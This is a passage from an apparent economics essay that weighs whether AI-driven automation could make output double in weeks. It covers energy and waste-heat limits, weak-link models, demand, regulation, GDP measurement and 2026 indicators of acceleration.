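| Energy supply | Doublings from today | Time at monthly doubling | Time at two-week doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts | 9 | 9 months | 4 months |
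| All the sunlight Earth intercepts | 13 | 13 months | 6 months |
| All the Sun's output | 44 | 3.7 years | 20 months |

Growth of this kind would therefore be brief, unlike the centuries of industrial growth or the millennia of farming. The middle row is an unrealistic target because it leaves no sunlight for plants or weather. Covering all of Earth's land with Binder's film would yield about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings.

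The economy would also use up some of these doublings while it was still speeding up. On Roodman's preferred curve, output must double more than sixteen times before its doubling time falls to two weeks, but the planet's sunlight could support only thirteen doublings. Each doubling of energy efficiency would allow just one more. Iron and aluminium production already uses at most twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, so better smelting could add only about two weeks of growth at a two-week doubling time. Larger savings would have to come from using less material or from producing things that need little material or energy.

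Waste heat would limit fusion and other energy sources that don't use sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so releasing heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the surface by about 0.7 degrees Celsius, before any climate feedbacks. That is about 1,200 terawatts, or six doublings from today's energy use. At nine doublings the warming would be about 6 degrees, though the oceans would delay it. Davidson and Hadshar place the limit where energy production significantly exceeds incoming sunlight, which is much too high, because heat equal to all the sunlight Earth absorbs would raise temperatures by more than 50 degrees.

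Solar power on the ground adds much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Panels do warm the planet somewhat where they are darker than the surface they cover, as in a pale desert.

Shulman expects waste heat to force industry into space. The rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and more room to radiate heat, and computers in orbit could send back their results without shipping any goods. Two billion is about 31 doublings, so an economy doubling every two weeks would reach that limit in only 14 months. Distance would also make that pace hard to sustain. A trip to Mars takes more than half a year, during which such an economy would grow at least 8,000-fold, so settlements would have to build nearly everything from local materials. Beyond the solar system, exponential growth must eventually end, because the volume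 within reach grows no faster than the cube of the time spent travelling.

### What it would take

Physics does not rule out production doubling every few weeks, at least for a few months. Sunlight can supply energy fast enough in Binder's design, and duckweed and algae already use it to copy themselves. Among other industries, Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but making robots, vehicles and chips plausibly could, because their supply chains are much longer. Posting earlier as djbinder, he saw no bottleneck in chips, but he was discussing growth with today's technology, where doubling takes about a year.

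An AI chip could pay for itself much faster than chipmakers could double their plant. Shulman points out that a chip costing about $30,000 could do work comparable to that of someone earning $100 an hour, so it would pay for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. But in 2022 TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had about $70 billion in revenue and about $100 billion worth of plant and equipment. Even if it had spent all its revenue on new plant, it would have needed 17 months to match what it already had. Shulman replies that chips are so valuable that buyers could pay far more for them. Higher prices would make it worthwhile to build a chip factory that would be used only for a short time, but would not by themselves reduce the materials it needs or the months it takes to build.

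Doubling in weeks therefore depends on one of two technologies that do not yet exist. The first is machinery light and simple enough for robots to build entire supply chains in weeks, including those for chips and the robots themselves. Binder has sketched such machinery for power supply, but nobody has a comparable design for the rest. The second is nanotechnology that can make most of what an economy uses from local materials and sunlight. Living cells are the closest precedent for this.

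## Would bottlenecks, weak demand or regulation hold growth down?

Even if factories could copy themselves quickly, the whole economy might not grow as fast. Many sceptics accept that AI will improve very fast but expect whatever improves slowly, such as work that only people can do, to limit output. Others doubt that anyone would buy so much output, or that governments would let companies produce it.

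### The arithmetic of weak links

The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. Conversable Economist recounts how the accident helped inspire Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development, which Jones now applies to AI. A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits production as a whole.

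Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is one half. Measuring everything as a multiple of today's level, output $Y$ then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{0.02}{S} + \frac{0.98}{E}$$

where $S$ is the amount of software and $E$ the amount of everything else. Doubling both doubles $Y$. If software becomes unlimited and nothing else changes, the first term vanishes and $Y$ is 1/0.98, or 1.02. Unlimited software makes the economy 2 percent richer.

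Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general formula. If a part of the economy with a share $s$ of GDP becomes unlimited, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises to

$$Y = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

times its old level. This assumes that the rest of the economy goes on producing exactly what it does now. But automation frees workers and machines, which could help with the remaining tasks. The last column of the table assumes that all of them move and are as productive there as those already doing the work.

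| Share of GDP that becomes unlimited | Output at elasticity 0.5, rest unchanged | Output at elasticity 0.3, rest unchanged | Output at elasticity 0.3, freed workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| One third | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Half | 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95 percent | 20 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 7.2 | 720 |
| 100 percent | no limit | no limit | no limit |

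Most of the gain comes from automating the final few percent of the economy. In the last column, automating the first half less than triples output, while going from 95 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to all work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited amounts of that work would raise output by just under a fifth. If the displaced office workers could all do physical jobs, doubling the labour available for those jobs, output would rise by nearly half. According to Conversable Economist, the published version of Jones's essay gives a gain of 19 percent for replacing half of all inputs. The formula yields that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

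### How hard are tasks to replace?

Jones and Tonetti cite evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. A survey of published studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because firms that face higher wages can also hand more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to swap than the tasks themselves.

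Computers offer a more direct test. A chip today holds tens of millions of times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it. But the share of American business income earned by computers and related equipment rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to about 3 percent because computing had become so cheap.

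Those figures describe machines that helped people with particular tasks. They are a weaker guide to machines that replace the worker, because labor would then no longer be scarce. The model also treats the list of tasks as fixed. In practice, an economy can drop a task instead of automating it. Binder's robot factories, for example, would not need payroll departments or driver's cabs.

### A history of automation

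Jones and Tonetti use the same idea to explain past growth. In their model, either people or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper. At the moment a firm switches, the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the speed of machines instead of the speed of people. Productivity growth is therefore

$$\text{baseline} + (\text{capital's share of income}) \times (\text{machines' lead})$$

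where the lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline combines improvements in people's work with any general gain in efficiency.

To separate these terms, they needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT to list tasks that businesses needed both in 1950 and today, and to estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. For American private business, the automated share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks not yet automated.

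Output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. In the model, concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for slightly more than all of that growth, leaving a baseline of −0.1 percent. Overall productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital earned 35 percent of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap was at least 3.2 points in all five industries examined, and 9.5 points in computers. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at tasks already automated, private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth.

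The result relies heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was half the pace in those answers, the minimum lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and turns negative in software. A preliminary version of the paper from January 2026 gave a lead of at least 5 points on a slightly different measure. The broader conclusion that better machines raise living standards mainly when firms can use them for more kinds of work is easier to accept, because it doesn't require a precise figure.

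### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward. Part of each year's output pays for research, which improves machines much more than it improves people. Machines take over more tasks, output rises, and so does research. Jones and Tonetti work through this loop twice.

In the first simulation, machines keep the lead they have had in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. The results for the next 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people must always do the last 3 percent.

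In the second simulation, the whole economy advances at the pace of the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May 2026 include a faster version, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth is 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. Even in that version, growth doesn't reach the 30 percent threshold until after 2040.

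A single measure of feedback, $\Phi$, explains why the two futures differ so much. It is roughly

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5 + 1.43\,x}{3}$$

where $x$ is the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year at the start. The 0.5 is the annual improvement in people's own work, the 1.43 comes from an elasticity of 0.3, and the 3 is initial growth in total output. Above 1, growth explodes, and below 1 it settles at a steady rate. Private business, with $x$ at 1.7, comes out just below 1, while the computer industry, with $x$ at 4, comes out near 2.

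Long-run growth in the slow simulation is thus higher than its first decades suggest. Its exact value of $\Phi$ is 0.95, and growth would settle at 19 percent a year if population grew by 1 percent a year for ever. With a constant population and the same $\Phi$, growth would fade to zero. A model so close to the threshold is a poor guide to the distant future, especially when $x$ comes from a chatbot's estimates.

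The choice of scenario has also changed the headline result. Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a February 2026 talk in which Jones and Tonetti put infinite income about two centuries away, even with full automation. In the March version, the computer-industry simulation reaches it in under 40 years. Both estimates include weak links but differ in how fast machines remove them.

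In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that growth will accelerate substantially only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Jones expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, so his argument is much more about when the change will come than how large it will eventually be.

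### Could machines remove the weak links quickly?

Jones and Tonetti think people will still do some tasks for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 machines will outdo people at whichever of these tasks the economy needs to grow. The blog forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Its main argument is that the low elasticity of substitution between people's tasks and machines' tasks stops mattering once people do none of the essential work. Other bottlenecks, such as energy, would remain, but an economy can build power stations much faster than it can raise workers.

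That is correct within the model, where full automation leads to explosive growth. The forecast of 2030 has much weaker support. It extrapolates rapid progress on computer-based tasks to physical ones, and assumes that robots now need more data, computing power and ordinary engineering but no new insights. Kindergartens also matter less to this argument than electricians, because building more factories and power stations requires wiring but not kindergartens.

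Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, which improves every task according to a fixed pattern. Companies therefore cannot direct research at the tasks that hold them back, although those tasks would bring the highest rewards. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no stock of digital workers that investment could enlarge. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such additions is far easier than building a model with them. Directed research would probably speed up automation, but firms have always had reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, so the tasks that remain today are partly those that decades of well-paid effort failed to automate.

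Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result of explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The weak-link formula gives an idea of how fast that is for production as a whole. If machines supply as much as anyone wants of each task they take over, and people move to the remaining tasks, then at an elasticity of 0.3 the share of tasks that people do must halve for every 1.43 doublings of output.

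| Pace of the economy | Time for people's share of tasks to halve |
|---|---|
| Private business since 1950 | 41 years |
| Growth of 30 percent a year | 3.8 years |
| Doubling every year | 17 months |
| Doubling every two weeks | 20 days |

Weak links therefore do not limit growth to a fixed rate. But to double every year while people still did essential work, an economy would have to automate that work almost thirty times as fast as American business has since 1950.

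### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are optimistic about AI's abilities but sceptical about their effect on GDP. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They stress that growth theory allows faster growth, and a textbook model with rapid automation produces explosive growth. But they argue that such results require five assumptions to hold together.

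Their first is fast automation across the whole economy. History supports them here. Jones points out that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but reading scans was only part of the job, and radiologists are now more numerous and better paid.

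Earlier technologies needed people to redesign the work around them, whereas AI that could do any job could also redesign the factory. Not every business has to change, either, because in Binder's model a separate automated sector can start very small and still outgrow the rest of the economy. But every step in that sector's supply chain must work without scarce human labour. The condition is therefore too broad as stated, although automating one complete chain from mine to robot is far beyond what any company has done.

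Growth of 50 or 100 percent a year does not strictly require automated research, the last item on their list, because Binder's rates assume existing methods. Doubling every few weeks, however, depends on machinery that nobody has yet designed.

More researchers may also help less than standard models imply. Those models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. If an experiment takes a month and its result determines the next experiment, a million more researchers cannot finish both in a week. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though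 probably later.

### Would people keep buying what machines make?

Moll and Imas's second assumption is that people keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. The weak-link problem can also arise from demand, because as automated goods become cheap, people may spend less of their income on them and more on things that remain scarce, such as a good location or another person's attention. Economists call the rising cost of slowly improving services Baumol's cost disease.

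Suppose people spend half their income on automated goods and half on human services, and production of the goods doubles every year while the amount of human services stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one half, GDP grows by 33 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second, 11 percent in the third and only 3 percent in the fifth. By then the goods account for only a few percent of spending, so doubling their production adds little to GDP. If the elasticity is 2, the goods take a growing share of spending, and GDP growth rises from 46 percent in the first year to 77 percent in the fifth.

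Which case is closer to the truth depends on how people would spend enormous incomes. Jones expects we may choose to value art, music and sport made by people. Much spending today goes on food, energy, transport and housing, where few buyers insist on a human producer. But people can spend a smaller share of their income on a product even as it becomes far better and more common, as has happened with computers. Erdil and Besiroglu include the preference for human-made goods among nine arguments against explosive growth. They consider most of the nine unlikely to be decisive, and they don't single this one out as a question that is still open.

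A preference for human service matters least in the early years of an industrial expansion. An economy that reinvests most of its output is producing mines, power stations and robots, and nobody minds if machines build those. GDP counts this new equipment as final output, so the preference limits consumption first, and limits total growth only once there is too little reason to keep building.

The third assumption is that someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it. Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that mass production must decline under full automation because workers are also the customers. If an economy produces $100 of goods and pays $60 in wages, and automation cuts those wages to $20, owners receive another $40. Total income stays the same, but sales will fall unless the owners consume or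 invest the extra $40.

Owners might well invest it, since growing industries buy machines from one another. But each firm would invest only if it expected other firms to invest too, or expected households to buy something eventually. Past automation offers limited reassurance, because displaced workers usually found other paid jobs. Governments could supply customers by taxing the owners and paying households, and Jones notes that rich countries already redistribute a good deal of income. A shortage of buyers could therefore cause a severe slump and postpone growth for years, but nothing about the technology would make the slump permanent. Whether people would save enough is a separate question, and depends on how much they would earn by waiting to spend.

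### Cyberattacks

Fourth, Moll and Imas assume that AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value. Jones makes the related point that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms forward. Damaging one link can stop the whole chain, even though nearly every link must improve before output rises sharply. A malicious user with an AI that writes software better than any person might attack the financial system or a laboratory that holds dangerous viruses.

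Losses from attacks would have to be very large and frequent to offset explosive growth. An economy that would otherwise grow by 30 percent a year still grows by about 10 percent if attacks destroy 15 percent of its output every year. A single attack sets the economy back, but it can then grow again at the old rate. Automated industry might be unusually vulnerable, however, because many factories could run on the same AI and fail together. The public reaction could also last much longer than the damage if governments restricted the systems involved.

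### Regulation and competition

Governments could restrict AI even before a disaster, by requiring that people do certain jobs, limiting the training of new systems or refusing permits for mines and power lines. Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they think high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strict regulation will be.

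Binder replies that competition makes restraint unstable, since a country that held back would soon fall behind those that did not. If a country with 1 percent of world output doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year, it would match the rest combined in about seven years. If it doubled every two weeks, it would take about 13 weeks.

Competition can also slow growth, because larger countries would have strong reasons to act while the fast-growing country was still small. They could refuse to sell it chips, or the Dutch lithography machines needed to make them. Restraint looks most workable before growth becomes very fast, since seven years is long enough for sanctions, treaties or military threats, but countries could hardly agree on any of these in 13 weeks. It would also require cooperation from the few countries that control the main supply chains.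 Binder's argument makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but it doesn't rule out years of delay.

Local opposition is harder for competition to overcome. A national government may want new power stations that people living next to the sites oppose. Builders could go to deserts or to countries with looser rules, but they would need longer transmission lines and supply routes.

### Land and other inputs that cannot grow

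AI can't produce more land, so the question is how soon a fixed supply would stop growth. The weak-link formula applies again, with land in place of a task that machines can never take over. Suppose land and natural resources account for 5 percent of the economy, the upper figure Trammell and Korinek use, and every other input becomes unlimited.

| Elasticity between land and other inputs | Largest possible output, as a multiple of today's | Doublings |
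|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 13 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

An input can therefore be important even if it earns a small share of income. If land were as hard to replace as Jones and Tonetti think tasks are, the economy could not quadruple. But this calculation holds technology fixed, and better technology can reduce the land needed. World output has grown many times over since 1800 on almost the same land, as fertiliser raised harvests and cities grew upwards. Factories also need much less land than farms for each dollar of output. Land is unlikely to stop the first few doublings, but sunlight and waste heat would still limit energy use after roughly a dozen doublings.

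### Delays and limits at different speeds

Some of these obstacles delay the start of fast growth, some slow every doubling, and others limit how large the economy can become. Which type matters most depends on how fast the economy would otherwise grow. The table compares an economy that would otherwise double every year with one that would otherwise double every two weeks.

| Obstacle | Economy doubling every year | Economy doubling every two weeks |
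|---|---|---|
| A one-year ban before growth starts | Starts a year late | Starts a year late |
| An attack that destroys half of all capital | Loses a year | Loses two weeks |
| A one-year permit for every new plant | Doubles every 17 months | Doubles every 4 months |
| People must always do 5 percent of tasks (elasticity 0.3, freed workers move) | Reaches the limit after six years at the earliest | Reaches the limit after 12 weeks at the earliest |
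| Fixed land with 5 percent of income (elasticity 0.5) | Reaches the limit after four years at the earliest | Reaches the limit after 9 weeks at the earliest |

In the last two rows, growth would slow well before output reached the limit. After that, growth would depend on how fast people improved at their remaining tasks, or on technology that saved land.

The permit row uses the earlier equation for building delays, $g = Ae^{-g\tau}$, and assumes that the yearly economy already takes half a year to bring new capital into use. A wait that recurs with every plant slows yearly doubling somewhat, but it can rule out doubling in weeks, however productive the machines are. A one-month approval would stretch a two-week doubling time to four weeks but add only about two weeks to a yearly one. The same applies to any other step that needs a human decision, such as a safety inspection, a contract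 negotiation or a court hearing. An economy could double every year with people still making many of these decisions. For it to double every two weeks, machines would have to make nearly all of them, or people would have to approve thousands of plants at a time before construction began.

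## Would GDP record such growth, and is any acceleration visible now?

Even if factories doubled every few weeks, measured GDP might grow much more slowly. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of all final goods, weighted by each good's share of spending, and that share can shrink as the good becomes cheaper.

### How much is a thousandfold increase worth?

Suppose people initially spend 10 percent of their income on computing. Over five years, computing output grows a thousandfold, doubling every six months, while the output of everything else stays the same. Measured at first-year prices, total output rises 101-fold. But those prices are badly out of date by the end, when computing costs almost nothing, so American statisticians keep updating the weights and link the results into a chain. Measured growth then depends on how easily people can use computing in place of other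 things.

| Elasticity of substitution | Computing's share of spending at the end | GDP after five years, as a multiple | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 percent | 1.1 | 2 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent | 2 | 15 percent |
| 2 | 78 percent | 16.5 | 75 percent |

The past looks most like the middle row. Quiggin (2026) notes in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that demand for computing has for decades grown about as fast as its price has fallen, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. The low GDP figure in the top row is correct, because more computing is worth little to people who are short of everything else.

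### What GDP leaves out

Measured growth does omit other gains. A price index can compare a product's prices only once it has been on sale in two periods, so it leaves out the benefit of the product's first appearance. If statisticians take years to add the product to their samples, they also miss its early price falls. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, a product could spread and become obsolete before they added it.

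Free services raise a similar problem. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate that social media brought in $36 billion of American advertising a year but gave users more than $1 trillion of benefit. The benefit figure comes from valuing users' time at roughly the minimum wage. According to the post, academic economists probably don't take this method seriously. Even if the estimate is right, $1 trillion was only about 5 percent of US GDP in 2019. Spread over 15 years, that benefit would have added about a third of a percentage point to annual growth.

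Work that companies do for themselves is harder to value. National accounts generally record software that a firm writes for its own use at what it cost to produce. If AI writes the same software for a hundredth of the cost, the recorded value of that investment falls. An AI company could use its own models to make years of research progress, and little of it would appear in GDP until the company sold something based on that research.

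Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the largest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. That could happen for a time, but growth in the number of power stations, mines and robots would be hard to miss.

### Trammell's objection to a single number

The economist Phil Trammell raises a deeper objection in an interview with Epoch AI, using an imagined economy whose only good is horses. People there would rather have ten horses than five, but no number of horses would make them as well off as a middle-class American today. Yet any index that doubles when the quantity of every good doubles would rise without limit as the number of horses grew. GDP can therefore overstate progress when an economy makes more of the same goods, as well as understate it when new goods appear.

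Trammell also describes how a good's weight in GDP tends to rise and then fall. A new good is expensive, so few people buy it. As it gets cheaper, people buy so much more that its share of spending grows. Eventually they have nearly enough, and its share shrinks, as food's has. At any time, most spending goes on goods in the middle of this cycle. Even if machines could do every job and made older goods in explosive quantities, GDP growth would depend mostly on the output of newer goods that were still hard to produce. Trammell doubts that this could keep measured growth near today's rate indefinitely, but thinks it might keep growth fairly low for a while, even in a world that already looked very different.

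His most surprising point is that GDP growth depends on the order in which goods grow. Suppose some people buy only wine and others only books. The wine drinkers receive 90 percent of all income in the first year, and the readers receive 90 percent in the second. Output of each good grows tenfold in one of the two years. If wine grows first and books second, each has a weight of 90 percent while it is growing, and chained GDP rises 63-fold. If books grow first, GDP rises only 1.6-fold. In both cases, the economy ends up producing ten times as much of both goods.

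Trammell says that real GDP growth between the same two dates could be any number, depending on the order of events between them. This can be avoided only if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each good however rich they become. The problem is usually small when growth is slow, because spending shares change little from year to year. It would matter far more if automation quickly shifted income from workers to owners while new goods kept appearing.

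### Doubling in a month when most output is machines

In the kind of fast-growing economy Binder describes, most output would be new equipment, buildings and the materials for them, so GDP could double every month while people consumed no more than before. If machines for making other machines are 5 percent of GDP, their production doubles monthly, and prices and all other output stay the same, GDP grows by 5 percent in the first month. After six months it is about four times its original size, and after a year it is 206 times as large and doubling almost every month.

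Falling prices would slow measured GDP growth. If machines became cheap so quickly that they never made up more than a quarter of GDP, doubling their production each month would raise GDP by only 19 percent a month, doubling it every four months.

GDP counts a new server as investment, but it counts computing that one business sells to another only through the final product, like the flour a baker buys. Output of machines or computing capacity could therefore double in weeks without GDP doubling. Electricity generation and tonnes of steel would be easier to check, though neither measures how much better off people are.

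### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of rapid automation in US statistics. He started from a model with a constant number of workers, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive each year. Growth accelerates in that model, but takes about 70 years to become extreme. By the time growth passes 20 percent a year, about 80 percent of income goes to capital.

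The model suggested several things to check, and Nordhaus added a test for errors in the statistics. An early draft, with data up to about 2015, gave these results:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Earlier studies and recent US data | Ambiguous, with estimates near 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | US productivity by decade since 1890 | Negative, with a peak in the 1950s |
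| Rising share of income for capital | US income since 1948 | Positive, up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | US private capital since 1960, adjusted for quality | Negative, with a slow decline |
| Rising share of information technology and other intellectual property in capital | US private assets since 1960 | Positive, though computers' own share had fallen |
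| Rapid productivity growth that official figures miss | Productivity in industries outside information technology | Negative, with no broad acceleration |

The last test works because better computers should make the firms that use them more productive, even if statisticians undervalue the computers. In the two positive tests, the trends were so slow that they would take about a century to reach the levels in the model. Nordhaus tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near.

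These results are stronger evidence against slow automation like the model's than against sudden automation. Hanson's post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The fourth test may even be backwards, because an economy that doubled every two weeks would have far less capital relative to output than today's. Its capital would have to pay for itself within weeks.

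### Twelve indicators in 2026

In *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Trammell and colleagues now update the tests. They keep three of Nordhaus's signs and drop the capital-output ratio because it could move in either direction, as the payback argument suggests. They add output growth, interest rates, energy use and other series. For each series, they use data from about 1997 to 2019 to estimate how much it normally fluctuates, then compare recent values with its 2010 level. A value in the top 5 percent of the expected range counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15 percent as mild evidence.

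| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; electricity generation; computers and similar equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; total energy use; two measures of automation along supply chains |

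The tracker reports no decisive evidence of a transformation. Six of its twelve indicators are rated mild or strong, whereas about two or three would be by chance if nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent. But both strong indicators are continuing trends that began long before today's AI. The method deliberately counts a persistent rise as evidence, so a strong rating does not mean anything has recently sped up. The signs so far are in what businesses own and who receives income, while measures of growth itself remain normal.

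### Data centres and productivity

More recent figures support much the same conclusion. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in November. Business investment in AI contributed to the upward revision. That growth is fast for a rich country, but isolated strong quarters are common.

Building a data centre raises GDP during construction, whether or not the AI inside later makes anyone more productive. According to Fortune and Tom's Hardware, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The increase equals about 1 percent of US GDP, but it contributes less than that to US growth because some of the building is abroad and GDP excludes the value of imported chips.

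Productivity is a better test of AI's effect. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, slightly below the average for 1947 to 2007. In February, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson was more optimistic, saying that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that businesses were starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Such investment can lower measured productivity at first, because firms spend time reorganising before their output rises. But five months later, the tracker run by the Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs rated productivity growth neutral.

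*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that falling working hours have driven recent productivity gains. In the 1990s boom, rising output drove the gains from the first year. Even from 1987 to 1995, when personal computers were spreading through offices, output grew by about 3 percent a year and hours rose. Automation would also reduce hours, so the recent fall does not prove that AI has failed. But explosive growth requires a surge in output, which has not happened.

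The division of income is changing more clearly. The International Business Times reported that employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The rest includes the earnings of the self-employed and some taxes, so not all of it goes to capital. The fall is slow compared with what rapid automation would bring. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 and labour's share, on a broader measure, falls from 60 to 45 percent, or almost four percentage points a year.

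### What interest rates suggest

Interest rates could give an earlier warning because they rise when savers expect to be much richer soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish formalised this argument in 2025, and the Stanford tracker uses it.

Hanson's assumptions about saving imply a real interest rate of 5 percent when growth is steady at 2 percent. Under the same assumptions, if everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30 percent in five years, the real rate on a ten-year loan would be about 17 percent. It would be about 9 percent if they gave the jump a 50 percent chance, and only 5.7 percent if they gave it a 10 percent chance. Actual real rates are well below 5 percent, so the increases are more informative than the levels.

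The Stanford Digital Economy Lab measures real rates with ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. It rates them as mild evidence, calling them elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. An earlier version of its tracker rated them neutral with the same description, so the change was small. Rates could also rise because of government deficits, borrowing to build data centres, or fear of a catastrophe, since people who expect to die have little reason to save. Investors could be wrong, but current rates suggest that as a group they do not confidently expect explosive growth within ten years. The rates are still compatible with a modest chance of it.

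### How soon could anyone tell?

A large jump in growth would be obvious. FAI fitted a simple textbook model to quarterly US growth from late 2020 to 2025. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would fall far outside the model's 99 percent range, and would be good evidence of a new trend unless the economy was recovering from a crisis. A quarter at 5 percent would not be good evidence of a new trend, so the recent 4.3 percent is unremarkable.

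It is harder to detect acceleration before growth becomes so fast. Li and colleagues calculated how many new ideas in AI research an observer would have to see to distinguish steady from accelerating progress. The observer knows the starting pace and how strong the acceleration would be, and decides once. With a 5 percent chance of error, the number of ideas needed is roughly

$$n \approx 3.2\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

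when $\ell$, the fractional rise in the pace of research that each idea brings, is small. Each idea moves the pace further from steady growth, so the evidence builds up with the cube of the number of ideas. Applied to the returns ratio of 1.39 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, their exact calculation gives:

| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the singularity |
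|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17 months | 7 weeks |
| Tenfold | 5 | 25 months | 8 days |

The observer can recognise acceleration while most of the time remains if progress comes in many small steps, but only very late if it comes in a few large ones. The singularity in the last column comes from a model without delays, so the dates are illustrations. Real observers would also need longer, because they don't know the starting pace and cannot see every idea. If they kept repeating the test, they would need stricter rules to avoid false alarms. These results concern AI research, which could accelerate well before GDP did.

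Official statistics would be quick enough to reveal an economy that doubled every year, since GDP would rise by about 19 percent in a single quarter. They would be nearly useless for an economy that doubled every two weeks, because it would double six or seven times within the quarter and twice more in the month or so before the government published its first estimate.

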